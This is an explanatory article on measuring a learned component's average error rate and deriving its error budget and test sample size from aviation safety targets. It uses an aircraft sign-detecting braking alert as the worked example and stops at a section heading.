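# Validating the average error rate of a machine-learning component and including it in a system's failure estimate

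## What an average error rate says about a learned component

A learned component is the part of a system that contains a trained model and the steps that prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs. Some learned components detect pedestrians in front of a car, and others read signs beside a taxiway. Such a component makes some mistakes even when it works as intended. Before it goes into a system where mistakes can hurt people, the developers have to establish its average error rate, usually by running it on test cases and counting the errors. They then have to work out what that rate means for the system as a whole.

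The example used throughout is an aircraft emergency braking system with a forward-facing camera, described in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025). While the aircraft taxis, a deep neural network searches the camera images for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. Other software then checks whether enough images in a short sequence contain a detection, and if they do, a controller alerts the crew. The pilots should spot the sign themselves, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted.

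### How a fixed model can have a failure probability

The sign-detecting network does not change after training. It always gives the same answer for the same image, regardless of which images came before. Whether it fails on a given image is therefore already settled, so talking about its "probability of failure" can look like a mistake.

The randomness comes from which image arrives. Nobody can predict the exact distance, light and dirt on the lens in the picture that the camera will take on the next approach to a sign. Some pictures are more likely than others, and reliability engineers call the probability distribution that describes how likely each one is the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, take the concept from the testing of conventional software. Reliability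 there depends on what users do with a program, so a bug in a function that nobody uses causes no failures. A list of permitted conditions may include fog, but an operational profile also gives the share of images that fog affects. Estimating such shares is a separate problem, which a later section covers.

Write f(x) for the network's answer to image x, g(x) for the correct answer, and Pr(x) for the probability that x is the image that arrives. The per-input error rate is then

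error rate = sum over all x of Pr(x) × 1[f(x) ≠ g(x)]

where the last term equals 1 if the network is wrong on x and 0 if it is right. The sum adds up the probabilities of exactly those images that the network gets wrong. Equivalently, it is the share of wrong answers in an endless sequence of images drawn at random from the operational profile.

Machine-learning researchers arrive at the same number from another direction. Their generalization error is the expected penalty, or loss, on new data. Under the "zero-one" loss a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. With y for the correct answer that comes with image x, this gives

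generalization error = sum over all pairs (x, y) of Pr(x, y) × 1[f(x) ≠ y]

= sum over all x of Pr(x) × 1[f(x) ≠ g(x)] = error rate

The second line follows because each image has only one correct answer, so the pairs with any other y have probability zero. Pai proves the result for a network that chooses between two answers, but the same argument works for more than two. The equality means that safety engineers can use machine learning's existing statistics for generalization error. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calls this error the probability of misclassification per input.

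Testers can only estimate the sum from a sample, because nobody knows the full distribution of images or has the correct answer for each one.

The zero-one loss also treats all errors alike, which makes it poorly suited to safety analysis. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, gives the example of a car that detects pedestrians. If the car misses a pedestrian, it may injure or kill them, whereas if it detects one who isn't there, it brakes hard needlessly. Safety analysts can account for this difference by keeping a separate rate for each kind of error. Pai, for instance, considers only scenes that contain a "No Entry" sign, so every error is a miss. This narrows the operational profile to those images without changing the definition of the error rate.

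### What a low average leaves open

People who report that a network is "99% accurate" may mean that its error is low on average over the operational profile, that its error is low in every kind of situation, or that it is correct on every input. Some invented figures for the sign detector show how much these claims differ.

| Situation | Share of images | Error rate in that situation | Contribution to the average |
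|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0090 |
| Dusk or rain | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| Fog | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.0060 |
| All images | 1.00 | | 0.0195 |

The average error rate is just under 2%, but in fog the network misses more signs than it finds. Fog accounts for 1% of the images and about 31% of the errors. If the same aircraft moves to an airport where 10% of the images are taken in fog, 10% at dusk or in rain, and 80% in clear daylight, the average error rate rises to 0.008 + 0.005 + 0.060 = 0.073, almost four times the original rate, although the network has not changed. A stated error rate is therefore incomplete without the operational profile used to calculate it.

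A random test of the average error rate supports only the claim about the average. Because no situation can contribute more than the whole, the error rate in a situation can be at most the average divided by that situation's share of the inputs. If a situation makes up half of all images, an average of 0.0195 guarantees an error rate of at most 0.039 there. For fog, whose share is 0.01, the bound is 1.95, which provides no limit because an error rate can't exceed 1. The guarantee is weakest for rare situations, which are often the ones that worry safety engineers.

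Training tends to make the problem worse. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, describes how statistical learning reaches a low overall error by trading performance on rare cases for performance on common ones. Its example is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with a very different mix of patients. The report concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. It recommends that developers catalogue scenarios and verify the error rate in each. This would support the claim about every kind of situation only for the situations in the catalogue, and the result for each scenario would still be an average. A 1%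 error rate in "clear daylight" could include total failure when the sun is low behind the sign.

Testing cannot show that a component is correct on every input. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10^24,000 possible forms. Mathematical proof can cover many inputs at once, but according to the National Academies, the available methods certify only narrow classes of small changes to an image and do not scale to large networks. Dong and colleagues argue that correctness on every input is also unnecessary, because every practical application accepts some risk. They think it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below a required threshold. This argument is persuasive where the threshold is itself an average, as in aviation.

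### Safety targets, per hour and per demand

A safety target is the highest acceptable average probability or rate of a harmful failure in a system. In civil aviation, the target depends on how severe the failure's effect would be. The following limits for large aeroplanes come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
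|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 (10^-3) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 (10^-5) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | about 1 in 10 million (10^-7) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion (10^-9) |

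The limits are order-of-magnitude figures. For catastrophic effects, a calculated value up to three times the limit could still pass. For minor effects, the figure is only a reference, and the manufacturer does not have to show by calculation that the system meets it. In addition, a single failure must not have a catastrophic effect, however improbable the failure is. Pai's missing alert belongs in the minor class because the pilots remain the main safeguard.

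A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the billion-hour figure comes from an overall objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one accident per billion hours.

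These targets are rates per hour, but a sign detector is needed only when a sign appears. The natural unit for its failures is the demand, meaning one occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as one approach to a sign. The hourly failure rate is the probability of failure per demand multiplied by the number of demands per hour. Delseny and colleagues calculate this for a car whose detector misses one obstacle in 1,000. In a city, with an obstacle every minute, the rate is 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 failures per hour. In the countryside, with an obstacle every hour, it is 0.001 failures per hour.

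For the aircraft, Pai assumes two "No Entry" signs per flight and an average flight of four hours. If the alert fails on one in 1,000 approaches to a sign, the probability of a missing alert is about 0.002 per flight. The FAA's usual method divides the probability for a typical flight by the length of that flight, which here gives 0.0005 per flight hour. For a ten-hour flight with the same two signs, the figure drops to 0.0002, although taxiing is no safer. The same risk on the ground is divided by more hours, so such rates should be compared with care.

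A single demand also involves many inputs. One approach to a sign produces many images, and the system can miss one image and still give the alert. The per-input error rate therefore cannot simply replace the probability of failure per demand in these calculations.

### How a fault tree combines causes

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with the unwanted event at the top and its causes below, connected by logic gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if any one of its causes does, while the event above an AND gate requires all of its causes to occur together.

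In Pai's system the crew gets no proper alert if the warning display malfunctions, or the controller malfunctions, or the learned component fails to confirm the sign. These causes meet at OR gates, since the system is a single chain in which any broken link breaks the whole. If the causes are independent, the probability at an OR gate is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each cause stays absent. With invented values of 0.0001 for the display, 0.0001 for the controller and 0.0005 for the learned component, this is

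1 − 0.9999 × 0.9999 × 0.9995 ≈ 0.0007

When the failure probabilities of the parts are small, the combined probability is almost exactly their sum, and the largest one makes up most of it. Halving the display's failure probability would barely change the total here.

An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its input events when those events are independent. For the aircraft to enter a restricted area by oversight, the pilots must overlook the sign and the alert must also fail. Analysts would not estimate the probability that the pilots overlook the sign, because the FAA does not currently consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible. Suppose the aircraft had a second alert, which worked from satellite positioning and an airport map. If each alert failed on one approach in 1,000, independently of the other, both would fail on one in a million. Two alerts that both relied on cameras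 would fail together in fog, a common-cause failure, and the true figure could be closer to one in 1,000 than to one in a million.

In an ordinary fault tree, a cause below an OR gate always produces the event above it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on run-time protection for autonomous systems, relaxes this assumption for faults such as misclassifications and missed detections. It assigns each link between two functions a probability that a fault in one spreads to the other. Setting every probability to 1 gives the ordinary tree. This approach suits learned components because many of their errors have no effect on later functions.

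### Neither hardware nor conventional software

The numbers at the bottom of a fault tree are traditionally hardware failure rates. Electronic parts fail at unpredictable moments, but failures across many identical parts follow a stable distribution, so engineers can measure the rate and use it in a calculation.

Software does not wear out. A programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur, and the remedy is to find and correct it. Testing every state of a complex system is impossible or impractical, so the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which means disciplined work on requirements, design, review and testing, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. The FAA defines a design mistake as an "error", which may cause a failure but is not itself one, and the recommended practice for aircraft leaves software errors out of the fault tree.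 Other industries take much the same approach. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, point out that the car standard ISO 26262 relies on adequate rigour to make the remaining risk from software acceptable, and that the general industrial standard IEC 61508 does not require failure probabilities for software either. The general standard provides for statistical evidence only in an advisory appendix, which covers software that has already run in operation without any change.

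Like software, a learned component makes repeatable errors, but there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. The network has generalized from examples, and as Kaindl and Kramer stress, this can always go wrong, so some errors will remain however careful the development was. Careful development still protects against mislabelled data or a badly programmed controller, but showing that the remaining errors are rare enough requires measuring them.

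Having a measured error rate makes the component more like hardware, but again only in part. The error rate depends on both the network and the operational profile, as the move to the foggy airport showed. Kaindl and Kramer suggest treating this dependence the way engineers treat electronic parts whose failure rates vary with temperature. However, duplicating a network doesn't give the protection that duplicating a chip does, because both copies of the network make the same mistake on the same image, while two chips will probably not fail at the same moment.

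Specialists disagree about whether the errors are random. Delseny and colleagues call learned models stochastic by nature, while Pai treats a trained model as fully deterministic. Distinguishing training from use resolves much of this disagreement, because training depends on a random sample of data, while in use the network is fixed and only the inputs vary. Whether the average error rate should be called a "failure rate" is still disputed, and the answer affects how an error budget can be set.

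*Synergistic Simplex* also describes the traditional way around the difficulty, which is to keep the outputs of learned components away from the functions that guarantee safety. Delseny and colleagues base the choice on how the model's uncertainty compares with the system's acceptable risk. If the uncertainty is far below the acceptable risk, ordinary engineering faults matter more and the existing standards are enough. If the two are similar, the analysis has to count model errors and engineering faults together. If the uncertainty is far above the acceptable risk, developing the component more rigorously will not help, and the system needs an independent safeguard to catch the model's errors.

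## Deriving the component's error budget from the system's safety target

An error budget is the share of a system's safety target that safety engineers allot to the learned component. They usually work from the top down, first listing the ways an aircraft function could fail and judging how severe each failure would be. The severity sets the target for that failure. They then draw a fault tree for the failure, divide the target among the causes at the bottom of the tree, and check that the causes combined still meet the target. Engineers choose the division using experience and rules of thumb.

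For a hardware part, no further step is needed, because the share is a limit on the part's own failure rate. A learned component needs one more step. The people who train the sign-detecting network measure its errors on single images, so they have to convert the limit on missed signs into a limit on errors per image. Pai works through this conversion for the emergency braking system.

### From the safety target to a single approach

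The top failure in Pai's fault tree is a malfunction of the alert, with a target of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The alert can malfunction by sounding when no restricted area lies ahead, or by staying silent when one does. It can stay silent even when all the equipment is on and working, if the network does not recognize the sign. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) presented the original version of this example. According to Pai, it wrongly treated a silent alert as a loss of the alert function. He corrects the tree but keeps the original numbers so that readers can compare the two analyses.

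With those numbers, the budget for missed signs is 0.0004 per flight. This is a tenth of the total, since the top-level target of 0.001 malfunctions per hour allows 4 × 0.001 = 0.004 over the assumed four-hour flight. The rest is available for the cockpit display, the controller and other hardware.

Pai then halves the allotment to 2 in 10,000, because the aircraft meets an average of two "No Entry" signs per flight and the alert can fail at either one. Two approaches with a failure probability of 0.0002 each give

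1 − 0.9998 × 0.9998 ≈ 0.0004

which is the allotment for the whole flight. He goes on to describe the halved figure as a limit "per flight" or "per taxi operation", but dividing by the number of signs only makes sense if the result applies to each approach. If it were a limit for the whole flight, each approach would get only 1 in 10,000.

Both assumptions are averages, and the budget changes with them. On a one-hour flight, the same tenth of the target comes to 0.0001 per flight. If there are also two signs, the budget falls to 0.00005 per approach, a quarter of Pai's figure. A manufacturer that sold the system to airlines that fly short routes or use airports with many signs would have to redo the calculation.

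The budget is also strict because the camera, network, controller and display form a single chain, which Pai calls the weakest arrangement for both reliability and safety. If the aircraft had a second, independent alert, engineers could allow each alert to fail more often, so Pai regards the single chain as a cautious starting point.

### From an approach to a single image

The software that processes the network's output checks 12 consecutive images and confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least six of them, consecutive or not. The number of images depends on how much time the aircraft has to confirm a sign. Pai gives a top taxiing speed of 30 knots, or about 15.4 metres per second, and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. The aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared.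 This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm the sign. The system therefore needs about ten images per second to fit 12 into that time.

Since a confirmation takes at least six detections, the component fails on an approach if the network misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images. Write p for the miss rate, meaning the per-input error rate on images that contain a sign. Pai treats the images as independent and identically distributed, like 12 tosses of the same biased coin. The probability that the network misses the sign in seven particular images and detects it in the other five is then p^7 × (1 − p)^5. There are 792 ways to choose the seven images. Adding up all the cases from seven misses to 12 gives the binomial formula:

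P(missed sign) = sum over i from 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i)

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For a miss rate of 0.1, the terms are as follows.

| Missed images | Ways to choose them | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 495 | 0.0000032 |
| 9 to 12 | 299 | 0.0000002 |
| Total | | 0.0000502 |

The component would miss about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the budget. Two approaches per flight would raise this to 1 in 10,000, so the requirement holds even if the halved budget applies to the whole flight. If the miss rate rises to 0.124, the formula gives 0.0002 per approach, which just meets the budget.

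Pai's requirements limit the network's true miss rate to 0.124 and the rate measured in testing to 0.1. The gap allows for a test sample that happens to be easier than actual use, and he uses it in calculating how many test images the developers need.

The limit of 0.124 has to cover unusual images as well as ordinary ones. Machine-learning researchers often assess robustness, meaning performance on disturbed or abnormal inputs, separately from performance on ordinary new data. Pai argues that the two should be considered together for safety purposes, and he proposes dividing the limit between them. If developers reserved 0.05 for misses due to abnormal images, 0.074 would remain for other misses. He leaves the method for choosing the shares to future work.

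He also limits the proportion of misses in any one set of 12 images to 0.187, which allows two misses but not three. The limit is the average number of misses at a miss rate of 0.1 (1.2) plus one standard deviation, all divided by 12. By the binomial formula, a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed the limit in about one set out of nine while still confirming nearly all of the signs, so the limit is more useful as a warning level than as a rule for every set.

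### Why a mediocre miss rate can be enough

A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can still meet a budget of one missed sign in 5,000, because it has to detect the sign in only six of 12 images. The sign is missed only if the network fails on at least seven of them. It fails on 1.2 on average, and seven is almost six times that. If the misses are independent, so many in one set will be very rare.

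The result is very sensitive to the miss rate, because the largest term in the formula contains its seventh power.

| Miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign on one approach |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.10 | 0.00005 |
| 0.124 | 0.0002 |
| 0.15 | 0.0007 |
| 0.20 | 0.0039 |

Doubling the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a missed sign almost 80 times as likely, and halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 makes one about 100 times less likely. Modest improvements to the network therefore make missed signs much rarer, but a test that slightly underestimates the miss rate can hide a serious breach of the budget.

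All of these figures depend on multiplying the probabilities of single misses, which is valid only if the misses are independent. Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light, and Pai acknowledges that they are not independent. Glare that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the others too, so the true probability of a missed sign can be far higher than the formula gives.

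### The confirmation threshold and false alarms

The developers could also make missed signs rarer by lowering the confirmation threshold, the number of detections the software requires to confirm a sign. If the threshold were five, the software would miss only about 3 signs in a million using the same network with a miss rate of 0.1, but it would also confirm more signs that don't exist.

Pai's example leaves out false detections. He assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign, and he considers only approaches where a sign is present. He acknowledges that the resulting requirements are too optimistic and suggests extending the model to cover false detections.

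Suppose, using invented figures, that the network wrongly detects a sign in 5% of images without one, that these errors are independent from image to image, and that the aircraft taxis for ten minutes per flight. At ten images per second, each flight produces 6,000 images, or 500 non-overlapping sets of 12.

| Detections required | Highest miss rate that meets the budget | False alerts per flight |
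|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 0.17 | 0.09, or one in 11 flights |
| 6 | about 0.12 | 0.006, or one in 180 flights |
| 7 | about 0.08 | 0.0002, or one in 4,000 flights |

False alerts and missing alerts are both malfunctions, so they share the target of 0.004 per four-hour flight. With Pai's threshold of six, the false alerts in this illustration would alone exceed that target. Images without signs are common, so even a low rate of false detections can produce many alerts over a flight. Raising the threshold to seven would keep false alerts from exceeding the target, but then the network's miss rate could be no higher than about 0.08, and a network with the chosen miss rate of 0.1 would miss about 5 signs in 10,000. Developers therefore have to consider both kinds of error when they choose the threshold.

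The threshold also explains much of the difference between Pai's result and the earlier one. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and used a Poisson distribution to calculate a highest permissible miss rate of 0.19. The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well when there are very many trials and each is unlikely to produce an event. Twelve images with a miss rate near 0.2 don't meet those conditions. Pai considers the choice poorly justified, although he notes that the earlier analysis acknowledges the binomial distribution is more precise.

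Comparing 0.19 directly with 0.124 exaggerates the disagreement, since the binomial formula also allows a miss rate of about 0.17 when only five detections are needed. The remaining gap still matters because, with a miss rate of 0.19 and a threshold of five, the formula gives a failure probability of about 0.0004 per approach, twice the budget.

### Whether a learned component belongs in a fault tree

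Pai's fault tree lists the network's mistakes alongside hardware failures and assigns them their own probability. He describes this as a departure from conventional practice, and many safety engineers would object to it.

The objection comes from how they treat ordinary software. According to DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developing a program to a certain level of rigour does not give it a failure rate, and a safety assessment cannot use the level as one. In 2024, a member of a system-safety engineers' mailing list said the US regulator's guidance gives software a failure rate of zero in fault trees because nobody can estimate the real rate reliably. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, replied that the regulation behind the safety targets does not exclude software. He conceded only that entering zero may be an acceptable way to comply.

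Engineers in other industries have faced the same problem. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) believe that the general standards for safety-related electronics rule out any design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements. A learned component has such a probability even if its developers do everything correctly, so in their view it cannot meet those standards directly. One of the five approaches they propose is to measure the component's rate of dangerous failures. Another is to add an independent monitor that detects dangerous outputs and brings the system to a safe state, so that the safety argument does not depend on that rate.

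Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, make the fullest case against failure rates for software. They focus on the assumption that running a program is a Bernoulli process, a series of trials like coin tosses with the same chance of success every time. Pai's binomial formula rests on the same assumption. They describe two programs whose failure could not have been predicted from their record of success. One adds one to a counter on every run and produces a wrong result when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero, so it works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run. The other mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a fault and fails the next day.

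The standard reply is that inputs arrive at random even though the program itself is not random, which is also why the fixed sign detector has a failure probability. Daniels and Tudor attribute this argument to Ladkin and Littlewood, who apply it to software in general. If the operational profile is stable, the failures have a stable long-run frequency that engineers can estimate.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, argues that neither example meets the conditions for a Bernoulli process. Testers must define a trial, which has a known starting state, a triggering input and an outcome of success or failure. They must also ensure that no trial affects a later one. The counter breaks the second condition because it carries information from run to run, and resetting the program's memory before each trial would remove the problem. The leap-year program fails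 on an input it never received during the test, so the test supports no conclusion about that input.

Ladkin's example is a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency and clears its memory after each command. UK nuclear regulations require a statistical evaluation of such systems. But he agrees with Daniels and Tudor that engineers cannot just look up the required number of tests in a standard and assume it applies to their software. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) had earlier set out to replace the statistical appendix of the general industrial standard, which they found sparse and sometimes misleading.

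The example of the counter hardly applies to the sign detector, because the network's output depends only on the current image. The leap-year example is more of a concern. If testers try the network only in summer, they never show it a sign half covered in snow, so the miss rate they measure can't be relied on for winter. Pai accepts that the miss rate may change if the inputs drift, and he treats it as constant only while their distribution stays stable. Retraining causes a similar problem, because an estimate applies only to the version that was tested.

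A failure probability is still meaningful, although these conditions restrict its use. An OR gate in a fault tree needs only a probability for each cause, and the average error rate over a stated operational profile is such a probability. Pai labels the entry in his tree "insufficient performance" to distinguish it from a random hardware failure. This seems a reasonable compromise, because entering zero would leave out the cause that the designers of a learned component most need to control.

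### The 2023 debate and the European regulator

When the aviation industry began to write rules for learned components, it had not settled whether a learned model has failure modes and failure rates at all. Two committees, SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, were jointly preparing guidance on machine learning for aircraft makers, which they hoped aviation regulators would endorse. In August 2023, Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, told the system-safety mailing list that this question had come up in the discussions. He described the topic as already controversial, with the same two camps as in the older dispute over software, and asked the list's members for their arguments.

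Members of the list had disagreed about a related point four years earlier, in *Failure Modes in ML*. Jones (2019) remarked that learned models "are essentially programs" and that programs do not always behave as expected. Hunter (2019) answered that it was too early to dismiss their failures as just software failures. If Jones is right, the convention for software should also apply to learned models. However, that convention relies on developers being able to correct design errors, which they cannot fully do in a trained network.

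According to Pai's post, a concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts failure modes and failure rates as valid concepts for learned models. Pai thought this contradicted EASA's position that software has neither. The two positions are compatible if EASA expects developers to remove errors from conventional software but to measure those that remain in a learned model.

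Even for conventional software, EASA does not always consider careful development sufficient. Daniels and Tudor report that the agency will not accept it as the only protection against a shared error that disables all flight controls at once.

By 2025, Pai expected aviation rules to require developers to assign safety targets to learned components and relate them to performance measures. The 2024 edition of EASA's concept paper proposes such a link, but he finds that it does not explain how to choose the measures, what values are acceptable or how to derive them from the target. His method is meant to supply that derivation.

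### Why the model cannot verify the requirements

Pai defends the binomial formula on the grounds that he uses it only to specify requirements. He reasons that the best possible component always confirms the sign, the worst never does, and random behaviour lies in between. He therefore considers requirements derived from random behaviour to be the minimum that the component must meet.

The limit on single images is still not sufficient by itself. A network that misses every image on one approach in ten, and no images on the others, has a miss rate of exactly 0.1 but exceeds the budget 500-fold. Pai's method guards against this by also keeping the original requirement that the component must leave fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed. He insists that developers verify all the requirements on images that are not independent, as they will be in use, and he rules out using the binomial formula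 to do so.

Developers therefore need evidence from whole approaches to signs. They cannot measure a miss rate of 0.1, put it into the formula and report 5 missed signs in 100,000 as a test result. The formula is useful earlier, when they decide what kind of network to build and how many detections to require. For example, a design with a miss rate of 0.3 would fail on about one sign in 26 even if every miss were independent, which is reason enough to improve it before paying for a large test. Pai has not yet validated the method itself and says that doing so would require a careful research design.

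## Calculating how many test cases are needed

The share of test cases that a component gets wrong is the best single estimate of its true error rate, but it can be too low by chance. A sign detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of missing nothing in a test of 1,000 images. Testers therefore use the test data to calculate an upper confidence bound, which would fall below the true rate in only a stated share of repeated tests, often 5%.

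The usual calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the operational profile. Developers have to check the second assumption separately.

### From a count of errors to an upper bound

If a component has error rate p, the number of errors in n independent cases follows the same binomial formula that Pai uses for his 12 images. Suppose the testers count k errors. The exact upper bound, known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of just 5%:

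sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

With any higher error rate, such a good result would be even less likely. A computer can solve the equation for p in an instant. If there are no errors, only the first term remains, and the number of cases can be worked out by hand:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

By the rule of three, about 3,000 error-free cases support an error rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. To support Pai's budget of 2 missed signs in 10,000 approaches, the testers would need about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign.

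*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection with laser sensors, derives the same number as the minimum needed to show that a component meets its limit when the test makes no assumptions about how errors are distributed. Any error during the test raises that number. Showing that a component exceeds its limit can take far fewer cases. If the detector misses three of the first ten signs, those ten are enough to conclude that its miss rate is above 1 in 1,000, without testing the other 2,990.

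### The risk of failing a good component

The zero-error test needs the fewest cases, but it also fails many components that are good enough. For example, if the limit is 1 error in 1,000 cases, a component with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000 is at half the limit. In 3,000 cases it makes 1.5 errors on average, and the probability that it makes none is 0.9995^3,000, or about 22%. Developers can improve the component's chances of passing by planning a longer test that allows some errors.

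| Errors allowed | Test cases needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 12 | 19,400 | 82% |
| 17 | 25,500 | 90% |

Every test in the table protects the public equally, since a component exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time. The longer tests also protect the developer, because a component that is better than the limit is less likely to fail them. A 90% chance of passing requires more than eight times as many cases as the zero-error test, so it may be cheaper to improve the component first. If the improvement brought its true error rate down to 1 in 10,000, it would pass the zero-error test about 74% of the time.

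*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI systems, also sets limits on both risks when calculating a sample size. Its example of a good component again has about half the permitted failure rate. The paper recommends adding simulated cases because people need a lot of time to label each test case with the correct answer.

### What 95% confidence means

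The 95% confidence level means that a component whose true error rate is at or above the limit would pass, on average, at most one in 20 repeated tests. This is different from a 95% probability that a component that has passed is within the limit.

Suppose a company runs the zero-error test on 100 networks. Ten have half the permitted error rate, and the other 90 are just above the limit. About two of the ten good networks pass, along with four or five of the 90 bad ones. Roughly two-thirds of the networks that pass are therefore over the limit, although the company ran every test correctly at 95% confidence. To estimate the probability that a particular network meets the limit, engineers also need some idea, before testing, of the error rates such networks usually have.

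The confidence level also accounts only for chance in the selection of test cases, not for wrong labels or a test set that differs from actual use. Where chance is the main concern, though, adding cases reduces the risk fairly quickly. To show that the error rate is below p, an error-free test needs about 3/p cases for 95% confidence, 4.6/p for 99% and 6.9/p for 99.9%. Going from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes slightly more than twice as many cases, and it reduces the risk of passing a component with an error rate above p from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000.

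### Why Pai's calculation gives 26,393 images

Pai's limits are 0.1 for the measured miss rate and 0.124 for the true one. To leave a safety margin, he halves the gap between them, which gives a tolerance of 0.012. He accepts a probability of 0.001 that the measured rate differs from the true one by more than this.

He then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. With ε for the tolerance and δ for the accepted probability, it gives

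P(|measured rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

Other methods need far fewer images for the same problem. Suppose the network misses the sign in 10% of the test images, and the testers want to show that its true miss rate is no higher than 0.112, with a risk of 0.001 of being wrong. The normal approximation treats the measured rate as following a bell curve. A value on a bell curve falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below the average with a probability of 0.001, so

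n ≈ 3.09² × 0.112 × 0.888 / 0.012² ≈ 6,600

For an exact binomial test, the testers look for the smallest number of images, n, at which a network with a miss rate of 0.112 would have at most a 0.001 probability of missing 10% or fewer of them.

| Method | Independent images needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, both directions (Pai) | 26,393 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, upper limit only | about 24,000 |
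| Normal approximation, upper limit only | about 6,600 |
| Exact binomial test, upper limit only | about 6,500 |

A small part of the gap arises because Pai's formula also covers the case where the measured rate is too high, which does not endanger safety. Most of the gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any values between 0 and 1, so it must cover the most variable case, a network that misses half of its images. For a miss rate p, the variance of a single result is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for that network but only about 0.10 for one with a miss rate of 0.112. This difference accounts for a factor of 2.5. Most of the rest arises because the inequality also overstates the probability of large deviations.

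Pai calls 26,393 a pessimistic worst case and mentions the normal approximation as a way to reduce it. His safety margin also increases the number of images needed. If the testers used the full gap of 0.024, an exact test would need only about 1,750 images. A network with a true miss rate of 0.09 would pass that test about 93% of the time. One with a true miss rate of exactly 0.1 would fail about half the time, however many images the testers used, because its measured rate is as likely to be above 0.1 as below. Developers who want to pass should therefore aim for a miss rate below the one in the requirement.

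Hoeffding's inequality is more useful when the test results are scores instead of right or wrong answers, since the binomial formula doesn't apply to scores. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate for AI systems based on how likely small random disturbances are to change a model's answer. They average this likelihood over many inputs and use the inequality to bound the error in the average. But their method scores only inputs that the model classifies correctly before they are disturbed, so the result is not an average error rate.

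The normal approximation works well for a miss rate near 0.1 and thousands of images, but it can be dangerous when errors are rare. In its simplest form, it estimates the spread of the results from the measured error rate, so when a test finds no errors, the calculated spread is zero. Ten successes in a row would then appear to prove that the component is perfect. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating learned control policies, uses the exact bound for this reason. The exact bound holds with at least the stated confidence for every sample size and true error rate, provided the trials are independent and identically distributed.

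An approximate interval can also mislead in less extreme cases. For small failure rates, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* uses p ± z × √(p/n), where p is the rate measured over n cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With three errors in 7,700 cases, the upper end of this interval is 0.00083, which is below a limit of 0.001, but the exact 95% bound is 0.00101, just above the limit.

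### Why errors on the training data don't count

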